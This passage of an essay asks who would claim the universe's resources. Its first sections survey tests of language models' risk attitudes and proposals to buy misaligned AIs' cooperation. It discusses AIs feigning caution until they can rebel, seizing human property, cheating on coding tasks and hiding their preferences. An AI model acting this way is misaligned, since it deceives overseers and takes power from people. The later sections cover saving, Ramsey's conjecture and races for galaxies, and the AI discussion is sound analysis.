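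How an AI treats small gambles is weak evidence of how it would treat large ones. If *α* were ten thousand times smaller, the AI would be almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, so its utility would look linear in money in any test with ordinary sums. Yet at the same odds as before, it would give up its chance at the universe for $3.94 million.

### What models do in tests

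In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can stop when they have enough. They put Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in charge of simple 100-step simulations. In one simulation, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target while random events pushed it up or down. The model earned one point for each unit it consumed, but lost ten points for each unit of deviation once the quantity had strayed too far. Both models mostly kept the quantity near the target.

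The models did much worse when they had two quantities to manage, even though neither quantity affected the other. Many runs started well and then drifted. In one, GPT-4o mini consumed more and more of one quantity until the level was almost 11,000 above a target of 100. By then the model was losing more than 100,000 points per step to gain about 300.

Another simulation let the model divide ten units per step between two goals with logarithmic returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first goal from step 11 onward. An even split would have earned about a third more, before counting the penalty for imbalance. Telling the models they needed to balance the goals helped but did not stop the failures.

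This behaviour resembles insatiable appetite, but it might only be repetition. The models were losing points, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest they may have been continuing patterns in their own recent answers. The experiment ran each model only ten times in each simulation, and the published results are examples rather than failure rates. Both models are small and date from 2024. Still, the results show that a system can understand a limit, stay within it for a while and then go far past it. A future agent that did this with real resources could claim a large part of the surplus without any use for it.

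*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models choose between gambles. It found that conversational models chose differently from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so there is no single AI attitude to risk.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tried to change that attitude in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that chose the safer option in only about 2 per cent of questions with astronomically large prizes. After they trained it to make risk-averse choices in gambles worth no more than $100, it chose the safer option in 70 per cent of the astronomical questions, where the stakes were up to 98 orders of magnitude higher than in training.

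The untrained model may have treated the questions as arithmetic problems, since the riskier options usually had the higher average payoff. The 2 per cent therefore doesn't establish that it wanted unlimited wealth. Seventy per cent is a large improvement but a poor safeguard, because a real AI might have many opportunities to rebel.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a cautious character and trained four models to behave like it. The character would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but would give up a sure $5 for a 75 per cent chance of $600. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, their two Qwen models still made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for Qwen models trained on worked answers instead. Character training had no such advantage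 in the two Gemma models, and the larger one refused gambles that it should have accepted.

Dhoot and colleagues also checked for side effects and found that all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, but their answers about seeking wealth barely changed. A model can apparently learn to avoid long shots without becoming less inclined to seek wealth. Forethought's ideal agent similarly always prefers an extra dollar but will not risk much to get it.

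The models in these tests chose between imaginary prizes, whereas claims about future AIs concern systems that could plan for years and act on what they want. Forethought concedes that a $100,000 gamble is very different from a real chance to rule the world. A misaligned AI that understood why people were testing it might also pretend to be cautious until it had that chance.

### Buying an AI's cooperation

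Several proposals for avoiding conflict with misaligned AIs depend on how easily the AIs' preferences can be satisfied. The simplest is to satisfy an AI's preferences when doing so takes few resources, as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such preferences to hunger, which good people feel too, but which can drive almost anyone to steal if they have no honest way to eat. For example, if an AI cared only about getting high scores from whatever grades its work, developers could promise it nearly the maximum score for every task, with a small bonus for doing well. It would then have little to gain by deceiving them.

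This works only for wants that take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose motives are 90 per cent of this kind and 10 per cent ambitious. Satisfying the easy ones could leave it free to concentrate on the ambitious ones, although it would still have payments to lose. Redwood also doubts that an AI vastly more powerful than people would stay under their control for the sake of such payments.

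Developers would also have to find out what an AI wants. The essay describes two informal trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice between a sure $50 donation to charity and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It reluctantly chose the donation in one trial and refused to choose in the other. It generally denied having preferences of its own. The denial could be true, or the model could have learned that developers dislike hearing about wants they didn't intend.

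Training AIs to be risk-averse could work for a wider range of goals. Forethought would accept an AI that wants paperclips, provided that each further paperclip matters much less to it than the last. It also argues that the training would shape an AI's final goals. Suppose an AI values every paperclip equally and knows that twice the resources make twice as many. If it is rational, it must be risk-neutral about resources. Training it to be risk-averse about them would therefore make it irrational, give it false beliefs or change its goals, and the first two would harm its performance elsewhere. Forethought presents this argument as a conjecture, and the argument would fail if the AI only pretended to have changed.

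An AI can also be too risk-averse. It might steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it rather than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394. With *α* at 0.01, it would choose the chance of $394. Such an AI would also avoid risky investments, so it would be unlikely to turn its wages into a large share of the economy.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their model, people and misaligned AIs are by default in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Being able to trade over a long period would change this, because each side would lose future profits by attacking. They argue that a right not to be harmed would do much less to prevent conflict, because it would not give AIs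 a reason to keep dealing with people.

This approach does not require AIs to be satiable. Salib and Goldstein's example is an AI that wants to find prime numbers and does every job better than people. It might still trade with people for server maintenance, because it would rather use its chips to look for primes than to control a repair robot. In return, it could offer something like a vaccine, which takes few of its resources to produce and is worth a great deal to them.

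A critic on LessWrong replied that an AI could build new workers for any task, and that keeping any human alive would eventually cost more than running a machine. Salib agrees that trade might eventually stop benefiting both sides, but expects this to take longer than people assume. He also accepts that AIs might come to own almost everything, but argues that people could still be very rich by today's standards, much as South Koreans prosper while trading with richer Americans.

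The proposals would therefore affect the surplus very differently. If most AIs were satisfied with few resources, or were risk-averse enough, they would leave the galaxies to other claimants. Property rights would let AIs with linear goals buy galaxies legally. Like the collector of Roman coins, these AIs could end up with almost all the galaxies, and might be far richer than any human altruist bidding against them.

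### Whether human claims would survive

All of this assumes that people have something to sell. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen criticized the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies as a failure of imagination. He argued that property rights are entries in government databases that somebody has to enforce. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish were stronger and took their gold. A superintelligent AI could also take people's property by force, or persuade them to sign everything away in a valid contract. Even if AIs respected one another's property to avoid the losses of war, they would have no reason to respect humans' property.

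Lermen also doubts that property would survive if AI turned out well, because an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it came to power.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Lermen had tentatively listed among the believers, replied with a third possibility. AI companies already write specifications for their models' behavior and train the models to follow them. Future specifications might tell an AI to serve its users, obey the law and defer to a corporate board, as an employer would instruct a good remote worker. Nobody would have much time to replace these instructions before the AI became superintelligent. The people in charge would mostly be rich and attached to the existing order, so money and ownership could carry over.

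Other commenters objected that models have learned to cheat on programming tasks despite their specifications, so they may not follow those specifications when far more is at stake. Lermen added that companies wrote these documents for chatbots, not for systems that could overthrow a government. Another worry was that a chief executive could quietly rewrite the specification in his own favour. Alexander thought this would be hard to hide from the staff, and pointed out that several of OpenAI's former safety teams had left to found competitors. But a whole company might act against everyone else, in which case its employees would have less reason to object.

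The bargain over the Milky Way makes the most sense under Alexander's possibility. If AIs seize everything, they use the galaxies for their own goals, and people have no claims to trade. If a benevolent AI redistributes everything, people may get new claims, but those who bought shares early have no advantage. Existing owners can sell galaxies only if AIs are obedient enough to protect property rights instead of replacing them with something they consider fairer.

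*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AIs will leave people their small share of resources, because systems trained on human writing may care about humanity at least slightly. Similarly, people would probably save a civilization of intelligent octopuses from dying out if doing so were safe and took few resources. Weak concern might be enough, because leaving people one star would take only about a ten-billion-trillionth of the resources within reach. In the budget model, the AIs' concern for people would be the satiable want.

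A critic of the essay compared the sunlight Earth needs to a few dollars of a billionaire's fortune, which the billionaire would hardly miss but still doesn't give you. The essay's author replied that billionaires cannot afford to help everyone who might ask, whereas humanity as a whole is a single prominent cause. Another commenter thought the outcome very fragile, because people might die out if AIs cared slightly less and might get a real share of power if AIs cared slightly more.

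The essay proposes waiting to build such AIs until humanity has learned how to keep control of them. That might take a thousand years, but a delay that long would put hardly any galaxies out of reach.

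## Do patient people end up owning everything?

If a long time passed before anyone settled the galaxies, the distribution of wealth would have time to change. People who want resources for the distant future can consume less now and invest more. Their share of all wealth then grows even if nobody sells or gives them anything.

Suppose two groups both earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth. The impatient group spends 4 per cent of its wealth each year and the patient group spends 1 per cent, so their wealth grows by 1 and 4 per cent a year respectively. The ratio of the patient group's wealth to the impatient group's grows by a factor of 1.04/1.01 each year. If the patient group starts with 1 per cent of all wealth, it owns half of it after ln(99)/ln(1.04/1.01) years, which is about 157.

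| Years | Patient group's share of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 1.8% |
| 50 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 157 | 50% |
| 200 | 78% |
| 300 | 98.5% |

Starting with much less wealth delays this by only a few centuries. A group that starts with a millionth of all wealth would own more than half of it after about 470 years. One person with average wealth in a world of eight billion would take about 780 years, if her heirs kept saving as she did.

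### Ramsey's two classes

*A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) ends with the conjecture that society would end up divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, imagined families that live forever and discount future enjoyment at different constant rates. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate keep saving and can consume more each year, while those whose rate is above it consume less and less.

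Ramsey used "bliss" to mean the greatest enjoyment anyone could conceive of, and he assumed a finite income could buy it. His thrifty families are therefore satiable, and many of them can be at bliss at the same time. A family would have to be insatiable as well as patient to end up owning everything.

In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), Robert Becker proved a version of the conjecture for a simple growth model in which households cannot borrow. The model has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. As capital accumulates, each further unit earns less. The most patient household keeps saving until the return, after wear and tear, has fallen to its discount rate. That return is too low to make saving worthwhile for the other households, so they spend whatever capital they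 have.

Even a tiny difference in patience is enough for the more patient group to end up owning nearly everything. If a group spent 1 per cent of its wealth a year and everyone else spent 1.01 per cent, then by the arithmetic of the first example the group would go from owning a hundredth of all wealth to owning half in about 47,800 years. On Ord's figures, almost no galaxies would move out of reach in that time.

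Becker's proof left open whether an economy would ever reach this state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, showed that it always does if households can adjust their spending continuously, and that the most patient household owns everything after a finite time. But if households decide only once per period, economists have constructed examples in which less patient households never permanently lose their capital, and one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

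The result depends on several assumptions:

- Preferences are fixed, so nobody becomes more or less patient.
- Property is secure, and nobody taxes, steals or destroys the capital.
- Households cannot borrow. If they could, the impatient would pledge all their future wages and eventually have nothing left to consume.
- Households live forever, which means in practice that every heir shares the founder's aims.
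- No new households appear. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, let newcomers enter with no wealth, and found that less patient people can then keep some of the capital.

In Becker's model, people who end up with no capital still earn wages, and wages have limited inequality in the real economy too. Capital has usually earned only 20 to 40 per cent of income in rich countries, and accumulating more of it tends to raise wages. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that wages will stop limiting inequality once machines can do all the work. They expect nearly everything to belong eventually to the people who are richest at that point, or to their heirs, especially those who save the most.

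Patient people who save can still fall behind if they invest badly. Trammell and Patel note that, among equally thrifty people with the same opportunities, those who come out ahead in the long run roughly follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose anyone can bet once a year on a coin toss that either triples the stake or loses it. Staking everything every time yields the most money on average, but the chance of having anything left after ten years is less than one in a thousand. Under the Kelly rule, a person stakes a quarter of her wealth each time, and her wealth typically grows by about 6 per cent a year.

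People with linear preferences have reason to maximize their average wealth across possible futures. If they did, they would own an enormous amount in a few lucky futures and nothing in the rest. In most futures, wealth would pass to people who were just as patient but more cautious.

### Patience without selfishness

Christiano's 2013 case for an altruistic future relies partly on this process. He argued that natural selection favours patience, whether or not it is selfish. Patient investors accumulate more wealth. People who care about the future may have more children in order to influence it, or use their political influence to shape the government of the next century rather than to win this year's disputes. Unlike wishes about one's own life, wishes about the distant future can keep gaining influence after the person who held them dies.

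Christiano argued that altruists who understood a long competition would gather resources too, so the ruthless would not be the only ones left, contrary to what many people expect. For example, if a woman wanted to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wanted to fill it with copies of himself, she would expand as fast as he did and create the happy people later.

Historically, patient people have mostly not ended up owning everything, and Christiano offered two explanations. First, people and organizations rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so the organizations that expand aggressively are the ones that value growth for its own sake. Second, other organizations find it hard to pursue growth as a means without compromising their values. So far, this has given growth-seeking organizations an advantage.

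The other explanation is that nobody can pass on their values exactly. Children form their own views. A foundation has to hire from the general population, and its staff slowly pull its aims back towards what most people want. Christiano thought machine intelligence could change this by letting each generation choose the values of the next.

AI agents might then be the most successful savers, since they could copy their goals exactly and would not have to die. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay objected that AIs, rather than the heirs of today's rich, would probably end up owning the capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than people could.

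Longer lives would also weaken Christiano's claim that selfish wishes lose out. Someone who expects to live for a billion years and cares equally about each one has as much reason to save as any altruist.

### How long a fortune keeps its purpose

The economist Philip Trammell has studied whether altruists should let their money compound and give it away later. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that American shares had returned more than 7 per cent a year over the previous century (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). At that rate, money doubles about every decade and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred years. Later donors would also know more about how to help. Two centuries ago, donors couldn't have known to pay for malaria nets, because nobody knew that mosquitoes spread the disease.

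Trammell helped design a fund for this purpose. It began with $1 million and a goal of raising $100 million, according to Inside Philanthropy (2021). If the world's private wealth is about $500 trillion, the original $1 million would take nearly seven centuries to grow to half of that at the rates in the first example. Trammell has said that a perfectly patient donor who wants to raise human consumption in general might have to wait around a thousand years before spending, and would probably never reach that point.

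The evidence from existing foundations is discouraging. The Conversation's *Family foundations change their priorities over time as new generations call the shots* describes a study in which 65 per cent of family foundations still supported organizations near the founder's home after 25 years. Many shifted their giving elsewhere as later generations took over. Location is only a crude sign of a foundation's aims, since some founders may not have cared about giving locally. But the study covers just one generation, and the patient group in the first example would have to keep its aims for about six.

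Suppose foundations keep drifting at that rate, about 1.7 per cent of them a year, and their money goes to people who, like everyone else, spend 4 per cent of their wealth a year. The patient group's share of all wealth then levels off at about 41 per cent, because above that level drift reduces the share faster than the group's lower spending raises it. Each percentage point of annual drift lowers the group's eventual share by about 35 points, so at 2.9 per cent a year the share eventually falls to zero. Converts from the impatient group could make up some of the loss.

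The foundations in the study were also not very patient. They held an average of just over $6 million and gave away $560,000 a year, or about 9 per cent. The foundations would shrink unless their families added money or their investments did unusually well.

Large endowments also attract people who want the money for themselves. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Immortality for Foundations Can Pose Big Challenges in Shifting Times* reports that trustees of the Bishop Trust in Hawaii paid themselves nearly $1 million a year each until the tax authorities threatened to remove the trust's exemption. It also reports that investigators looked into the Hershey Trust's purchase of a golf club for three times its assessed value, which benefited at least one trustee. Albert Barnes tried to keep his art collection at his home in Merion, but it later moved to Philadelphia.

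Some foundations try to prevent drift from their founders' aims by choosing people who share them. The Bradley Foundation, for example, screens new board members and staff for agreement with its founders' philosophy, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. Institutions can also last long enough for compounding to matter, as the London charity ScotsCare did when it reached its 400th anniversary in 2011. But charities that survived are easier to find than those that failed, and a charity can last for centuries without growing much.

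Other donors do not want their money to last. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, argued in 1929 that foundations should have limited lives because society's problems change. News From The States reports that his fund closed in 1948, ahead of his deadline. Davies's *The Gates Foundation and timescales for philanthropy* discusses Bill Gates's plan to give away 99 per cent of his wealth and close his foundation within 20 years. These donors may do more good by spending sooner, but they leave the long-run competition for resources to others.

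Laws also limit accumulation. American foundations must generally pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, which would stop the patient group in the first example from growing. Trammell and Patel expect this minimum to have almost no effect if automation raises interest rates far above 5 per cent.

Trammell and Patel consider a steep global tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after automation, though governments could also require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth. In the first example, an annual tax of 3 per cent on the patient group alone would cancel its advantage. Owners could avoid such a tax by moving investments to another country, or perhaps into space. If governments capped inequality, Trammell and Patel think families with the most children might end up owning most of the wealth instead.

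### Whether there is enough time

Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, warn that the most important decisions may come before patient people can gain a large share of wealth by saving. In the example, the patient group's share grows only from 1 per cent to 1.8 per cent after 20 years. If people divided up the galaxies then, starting wealth would matter far more than patience.

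Faster economic growth might not speed up the patient group's gains. In the standard model with logarithmic utility, people who live off their investments spend a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount rate, whatever those investments earn. In a boom, the impatient group would therefore still spend 4 per cent of its wealth a year and the patient group 1 per cent, and the patient group would still need about a century and a half to own half the wealth. If the two groups instead kept spending 80 and 20 per cent of their income, and investments returned 100 per cent a year, the patient group would pass half in the twelfth year. The timing therefore depends heavily on how today's rich would respond to a sudden boom, and nobody has observed one on that scale.

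Patient people could acquire land more quickly by trading than by saving. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90 per cent as much as owning it outright. Someone who buys land and sells such a lease therefore pays about 10 per cent of the price to own the land once the lease ends. If the same discount applied to the following century, ownership starting in 200 years would cost 1 per cent of the full price. A patient group with 1 per cent of the world's land by value could, in principle, exchange it for ownership of all the land from that date. In practice, such large purchases would raise the price, and the sellers' descendants would have to honour a deal they had not made.

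### Who can bear to wait

Patience can serve any aim, because money saved for shrines compounds as fast as money saved for hospitals. Trammell accepts that a group with strange values could gain control of the world by saving. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think altruists are likely to save more than others, because investing lets them help more people later.

But altruists also have unusually strong reasons to spend now. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, Trammell thought patient donors should still wait, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments and other donors would pay to reduce it. Many altruists would find this advice hard to follow. A miser, or a believer saving for a temple his descendants will build, has fewer emergencies that might tempt him to spend his savings.

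Altruists may also hesitate to make anything permanent, as Crawford pointed out. Someone who thinks only about the next few years may act more boldly and still change the distant future. Crawford's example is President Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. A patient group could save for a century and then find that an impatient government had already given away the resources the group hoped to buy.

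## If unowned resources go to whoever arrives first, which values win?

Saving makes people richer, but they can buy a galaxy only from someone who already owns it. Under first possession, an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first, so nobody owns a galaxy until a probe lands there.

Giving a resource to whoever arrives first identifies a single owner, except in the rare case of a tie. Haddock argues in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* that any rule that ranks claimants on one scale has this apparent advantage. For example, giving each resource to the tallest claimant would also identify a single owner.

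First possession can also make people claim things too early. Suppose a valley is worthless now but will be worth $100,000 when a railway arrives in 20 years. The valley goes to the first person who moves in and stays, and staying costs $5,000 a year. Moving in just as the railway arrives would cost nothing, but a rival could come a year earlier and still make $95,000, and someone else could come a year before that. With enough identical rivals, somebody moves in today and spends $100,000 to hold land worth $100,000, so nobody ends up richer.

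Economists call this loss rent dissipation. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, explains that it can come from racing or from overuse, depending on what the taker gets to own. People race to a lake if the first to reach it owns all of it, and they overfish it if each person owns only the fish they catch.

Some races waste only part of the prize. If one woman could live in the valley for $3,000 a year, she would also have to move in today, but she would spend only $60,000 and keep $40,000. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* notes that early models predicted total waste because they assumed identical rivals, while later theory and observation found that some of the value survives. That surviving value goes to whoever can race at the lowest cost, who may not be the person with the best use for the land.

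### Selection at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models space colonization under first possession. Colonists launch "seeds", probes that land at a star, build an economy there and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land keeps the star, because he cannot see how anyone could enforce property rights in empty star systems against ships travelling at a large fraction of light speed.

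Suppose each colony grows for 100 years before launching, and ten of its seeds survive to found new colonies. A colony that launched after 80 years might found only two, but its descendants would pull ahead and still double in number with each generation. Some of them could then leave even earlier. Launches stop getting earlier only when leaving any sooner would make the lineage die out, which is when an average of exactly one seed from each colony survives, however many it launches.

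Colonists at the front would also devote many of their resources to making their seeds tougher. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the risk per light year raises the odds to one in a million, and halving the risk again raises them to one in a thousand. A colony that devotes resources to music or long lives instead loses its place at the front. After enough generations, the front would consist of expansionists, who value gaining territory or copies of themselves for its own sake.

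Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists in a hurry might leave most of the starlight unused, since building collectors around a star could take too long. Slower colonists could follow and use what the first wave left, but a second wave at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover only about half as much space.

Hanson (2008) argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that a colony at the front can leave a few settlers behind almost without slowing down, and that those settlers can then develop the whole region. Selection acts only weakly against this. Obsessive racers could therefore lead the wave while the settlers behind them shaped the galaxies to suit their own values, which Hanson thinks could be fairly arbitrary.

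His model needs colonists with varied values, little central control and many generations of competition. He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. One assumption is that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light years in a single trip, but Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would fly straight from the Sun to other galaxies. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that this would allow only a few generations, so selection would have much less time to work.

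### Altruists who race first

Carl Shulman replied to Hanson's argument in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive. In his scenario, they could expand at nearly top speed until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives. Christiano made the same point about altruists the following year.

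The Eudaimonians' probes would need extra instructions about what to do after the race, but every probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to this data. They could be even shorter if the probe only had to obey orders that arrived later. Because fuel, shielding and machinery would weigh far more than the data, the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts and arrive about four days after them.

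The expansion of space puts everything beyond about 16.5 billion light years out of reach, so the race ends long before a difference of four days can matter. Without that limit, this handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them.

The next table extends one of Shulman's examples, in which the civilizations start 10 light years apart. It assumes that they launch at the same time, that nothing delays either on the way, and that each reachable galaxy goes to whoever arrives first.

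| Eudaimonians' handicap in speed | Delay over 10 billion light years | Their share of the galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| one part in a trillion | 4 days | 49.9% |
| one part in 10 billion | 1 year | 44% |
| one part in a billion | 10 years | 3% |
| one part in 100 million | 100 years | 0.003% |

A handicap of a trillionth makes no difference, as Shulman said, but one not much larger would be ruinous. Shulman expected meteorite impacts, supernovas and uneven distances between stars to matter far more than a handicap of a trillionth. If they often delayed probes by centuries, even the handicap in the last row would hardly matter.

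The plan also requires the probes' goals to stay the same for billions of years. Living things change because they copy their genes imperfectly, but computers can keep several copies of a file and compare them. If each copy of an instruction had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error, a majority of seven copies would be wrong only about 35 times in a trillion. Selection at Hanson's frontier would then have little new variation to act on, although it could still favor some of the values that people sent out at the start over others.

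In the first comment on the post, Hanson agreed that a group controlling much of the initial frontier could end up with much of the unburned resources. But he warned that this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control", since the group would have to compete as hard as everyone else and stop only when it had fallen too far behind to matter. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The probe's designer would still need the foresight.

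Another commenter doubted that anyone would build such a probe, since it would do nothing for the people who paid for it. Shulman thought it would be harder to raise money for the Locusts than for probes that would later do something worthwhile. A launch would need a huge effort, and few people would support machines that only copy themselves. People raising money for the other probes could promise backers defence, scientific knowledge or other things they valued.

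The same commenter worried that the probes might suffer. A probe that ran out of energy between stars might experience something like starving, and a race would send out enormous numbers of them. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of fuel, shielding and machinery, with little room for computation. Even if their control programs felt as bad as possible, the happy population would later run on far more resources. The commenter became less pessimistic. But this reply depends on the happy population eventually existing, so it doesn't apply to probes that fail or belong to Locusts.

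### How much a race would burn

Instructions may be the altruists' smallest handicap. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) imagines Locusts who burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Altruists would hate to do this because they want to use the galaxy. If they refused, and started 10 light years from the Locusts as before, they would keep a region only about 1,000 light years across.

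Two groups that both want to use galaxies could agree to slow down, since both lose by burning them. Altruists can't make that deal with Locusts, who value the burning itself, so they would have to burn galaxies too or fall behind. Shulman thinks altruists should burn galaxies early on, when a faster probe may have many descendants, and stop as the universe fills up. About half of the reachable volume lies in the outer fifth of the radius, so altruists who burned everything closer in would still have about half of their territory left to use.

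Sandberg's calculations suggest that speed alone would not require burning much matter. The Sun's planets and other matter could power probes at 87 per cent of light speed. A civilization would have to gather matter from a region 464 times as wide to launch probes so close to light speed that even the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang became dangerous. That region would have 100 million times the volume, but using it would take at most about 0.04 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way. Dust and gas would probably destroy ordinary probes at much lower speeds.

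Once everyone had reached the same speed limit, racers could still send more probes to each target to improve their chance of arriving first. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets. Competing to send more of them could use up any amount of resources, just as the settlers used up the value of the valley. Forethought is also very uncertain how much would be wasted, partly because nobody knows how quickly a probe could harvest most of a star's energy.

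Starting wealth may matter more than values. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups start at the same place and time and can see each other's plans. The richer group wins every target by sending slightly faster probes to the same galaxies. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer one would see this and respond. At the speed limit, the richer group would no longer be certain to win, though it could still launch more probes.

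In another of Sandberg's examples, the poorer group wins by planning better. The richer group uses 80 per cent of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light years away in 240 years. The poorer group could get there in about 360 years if it left directly. If it first settled nearby stars and used their resources for a faster launch, it could arrive in as little as 214 years. It would have to gather resources for at least 7 years but no more than about 40. This strategy works only if the richer group is careless, because the richer group could do the same and win again.

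Leaving first is not always an advantage. On a journey of a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the ship one part in a billion faster. Rational rivals might therefore all wait until their technology stopped improving. But then the richer group would win, so the poorer one would have a reason to launch early and in secret.

### People who stay at home

People with satiable preferences have little reason to race for unowned resources. If a woman can live as well as she wants on a tiny part of the Sun's output, it isn't worth her while to race for a galaxy she will never visit. Under first possession, expansionists get that galaxy without paying her anything.

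If a family had owned the valley from the start, a settler would have paid them up to $100,000 for it. In the race, the settlers spent that money on living in an empty valley for 20 years. Similarly, racers would spend resources on extra speed and probes that they might otherwise have paid to people who had no use for distant galaxies. The bargain over the Milky Way works because the majority has something to give up. Without prior claims, the majority could offer only to stay out of a race it did not want to enter.

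A satiable person could launch probes and sell the rights to whatever they reached. She would then be racing too, and if many others did the same, competition would eliminate most of her profit.

People at home would still own sunlight, metals and factories, and expansionists might pay well for these if a little more wealth could win them every galaxy. The people at home would lose this bargaining power after the last important launch, and they might not have much to begin with, because Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that launching would take relatively little energy.

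Some satiable people might join the race to protect themselves. One of Shulman's commenters thought defence against alien colonization waves was a more plausible reason to send probes than bringing back resources. People who wanted only the Milky Way might claim nearby galaxies to keep Locusts at a distance. But the desire for safety is satiable too, so they would stop once they felt safe and leave everything further out to the racers.

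### Holding a galaxy

Arriving first matters much less if someone stronger can arrive later and take over. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony could repel invaders, since attackers would have to carry everything they needed across space. Conquest would then use more resources than it gained. Destroying a colony with long-range weapons might take few resources, but it would not give the attackers control of the colony's resources.

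Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay by Beren Millidge, which explains that one problem for attackers is that their ships must carry fuel to slow down at their destination, and accelerating that fuel at launch takes still more energy. By Sandberg's formula, a ship travelling at 87 per cent of light speed must weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its cargo, even with a perfect engine. With a fusion rocket, it must weigh about 64,000 times as much. Peaceful settlers also have to brake, but they can send a tiny machine and build the rest on arrival, whereas invaders would face someone who had been building for thousands or millions of years.

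Defenders could also threaten to destroy whatever they were about to lose. Sandberg assumes that advanced civilizations could turn matter into energy and waste it, leaving an invader with less than it had spent on the attack. This would deter invaders who wanted resources, but not a fanatic who wanted to stop other people from living in ways he thought wrong, because wasting the galaxy's resources would also stop them.

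Even successful defence could use up or waste resources. Hanson notes that targets can evade distant weapons by moving unpredictably, but collectors around a star have to stay near it, so an owner might have to choose between using a galaxy efficiently and being hard to hit. One of Shulman's commenters feared that altruists would have to put all their resources into weapons. Shulman accepted that threats might spoil very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years, but said that the owners could still use the resources quickly. However, Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources before the universe has cooled can reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10³⁰.

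Carlsmith is wary of confident claims that space favours defence. If it does not, altruists might need to match the Locusts weapon for weapon, and Locusts who enjoyed building weapons would have no interest in an arms treaty.

Experts also disagree about whether settling space would make war more dangerous. Émile Torres argued in Nautilus that conflict in a colonized universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to an earlier paper by Torres, calls that picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" but agrees that people should take the risk of vast suffering seriously.

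Nearer Earth, attackers may have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that current military technology, better ways to move equipment in space and better tracking all favour the side that strikes first. The argument concerns satellites near Earth, so it is little evidence about war between galaxies. But every probe would start from the small region around the Sun, where a group could destroy its rivals' launchers before their probes left. A short war there could decide who owned every galaxy, even if nobody could ever conquer one.

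### Futures that nobody chose

Competition could also push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, which Assadi calls an "evolutionary future" in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers when the two groups fought. Farming spread over most of the world without anyone deciding that it should.

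Expansion into space could work the same way. Many of the people who sent out the first probes might want happy descendants, art or scientific knowledge. If pursuing those goals slowed them even slightly, their share of the frontier would shrink, and they might abandon the goals to keep pace. Shulman's altruists avoid this by postponing what they want instead of giving it up.

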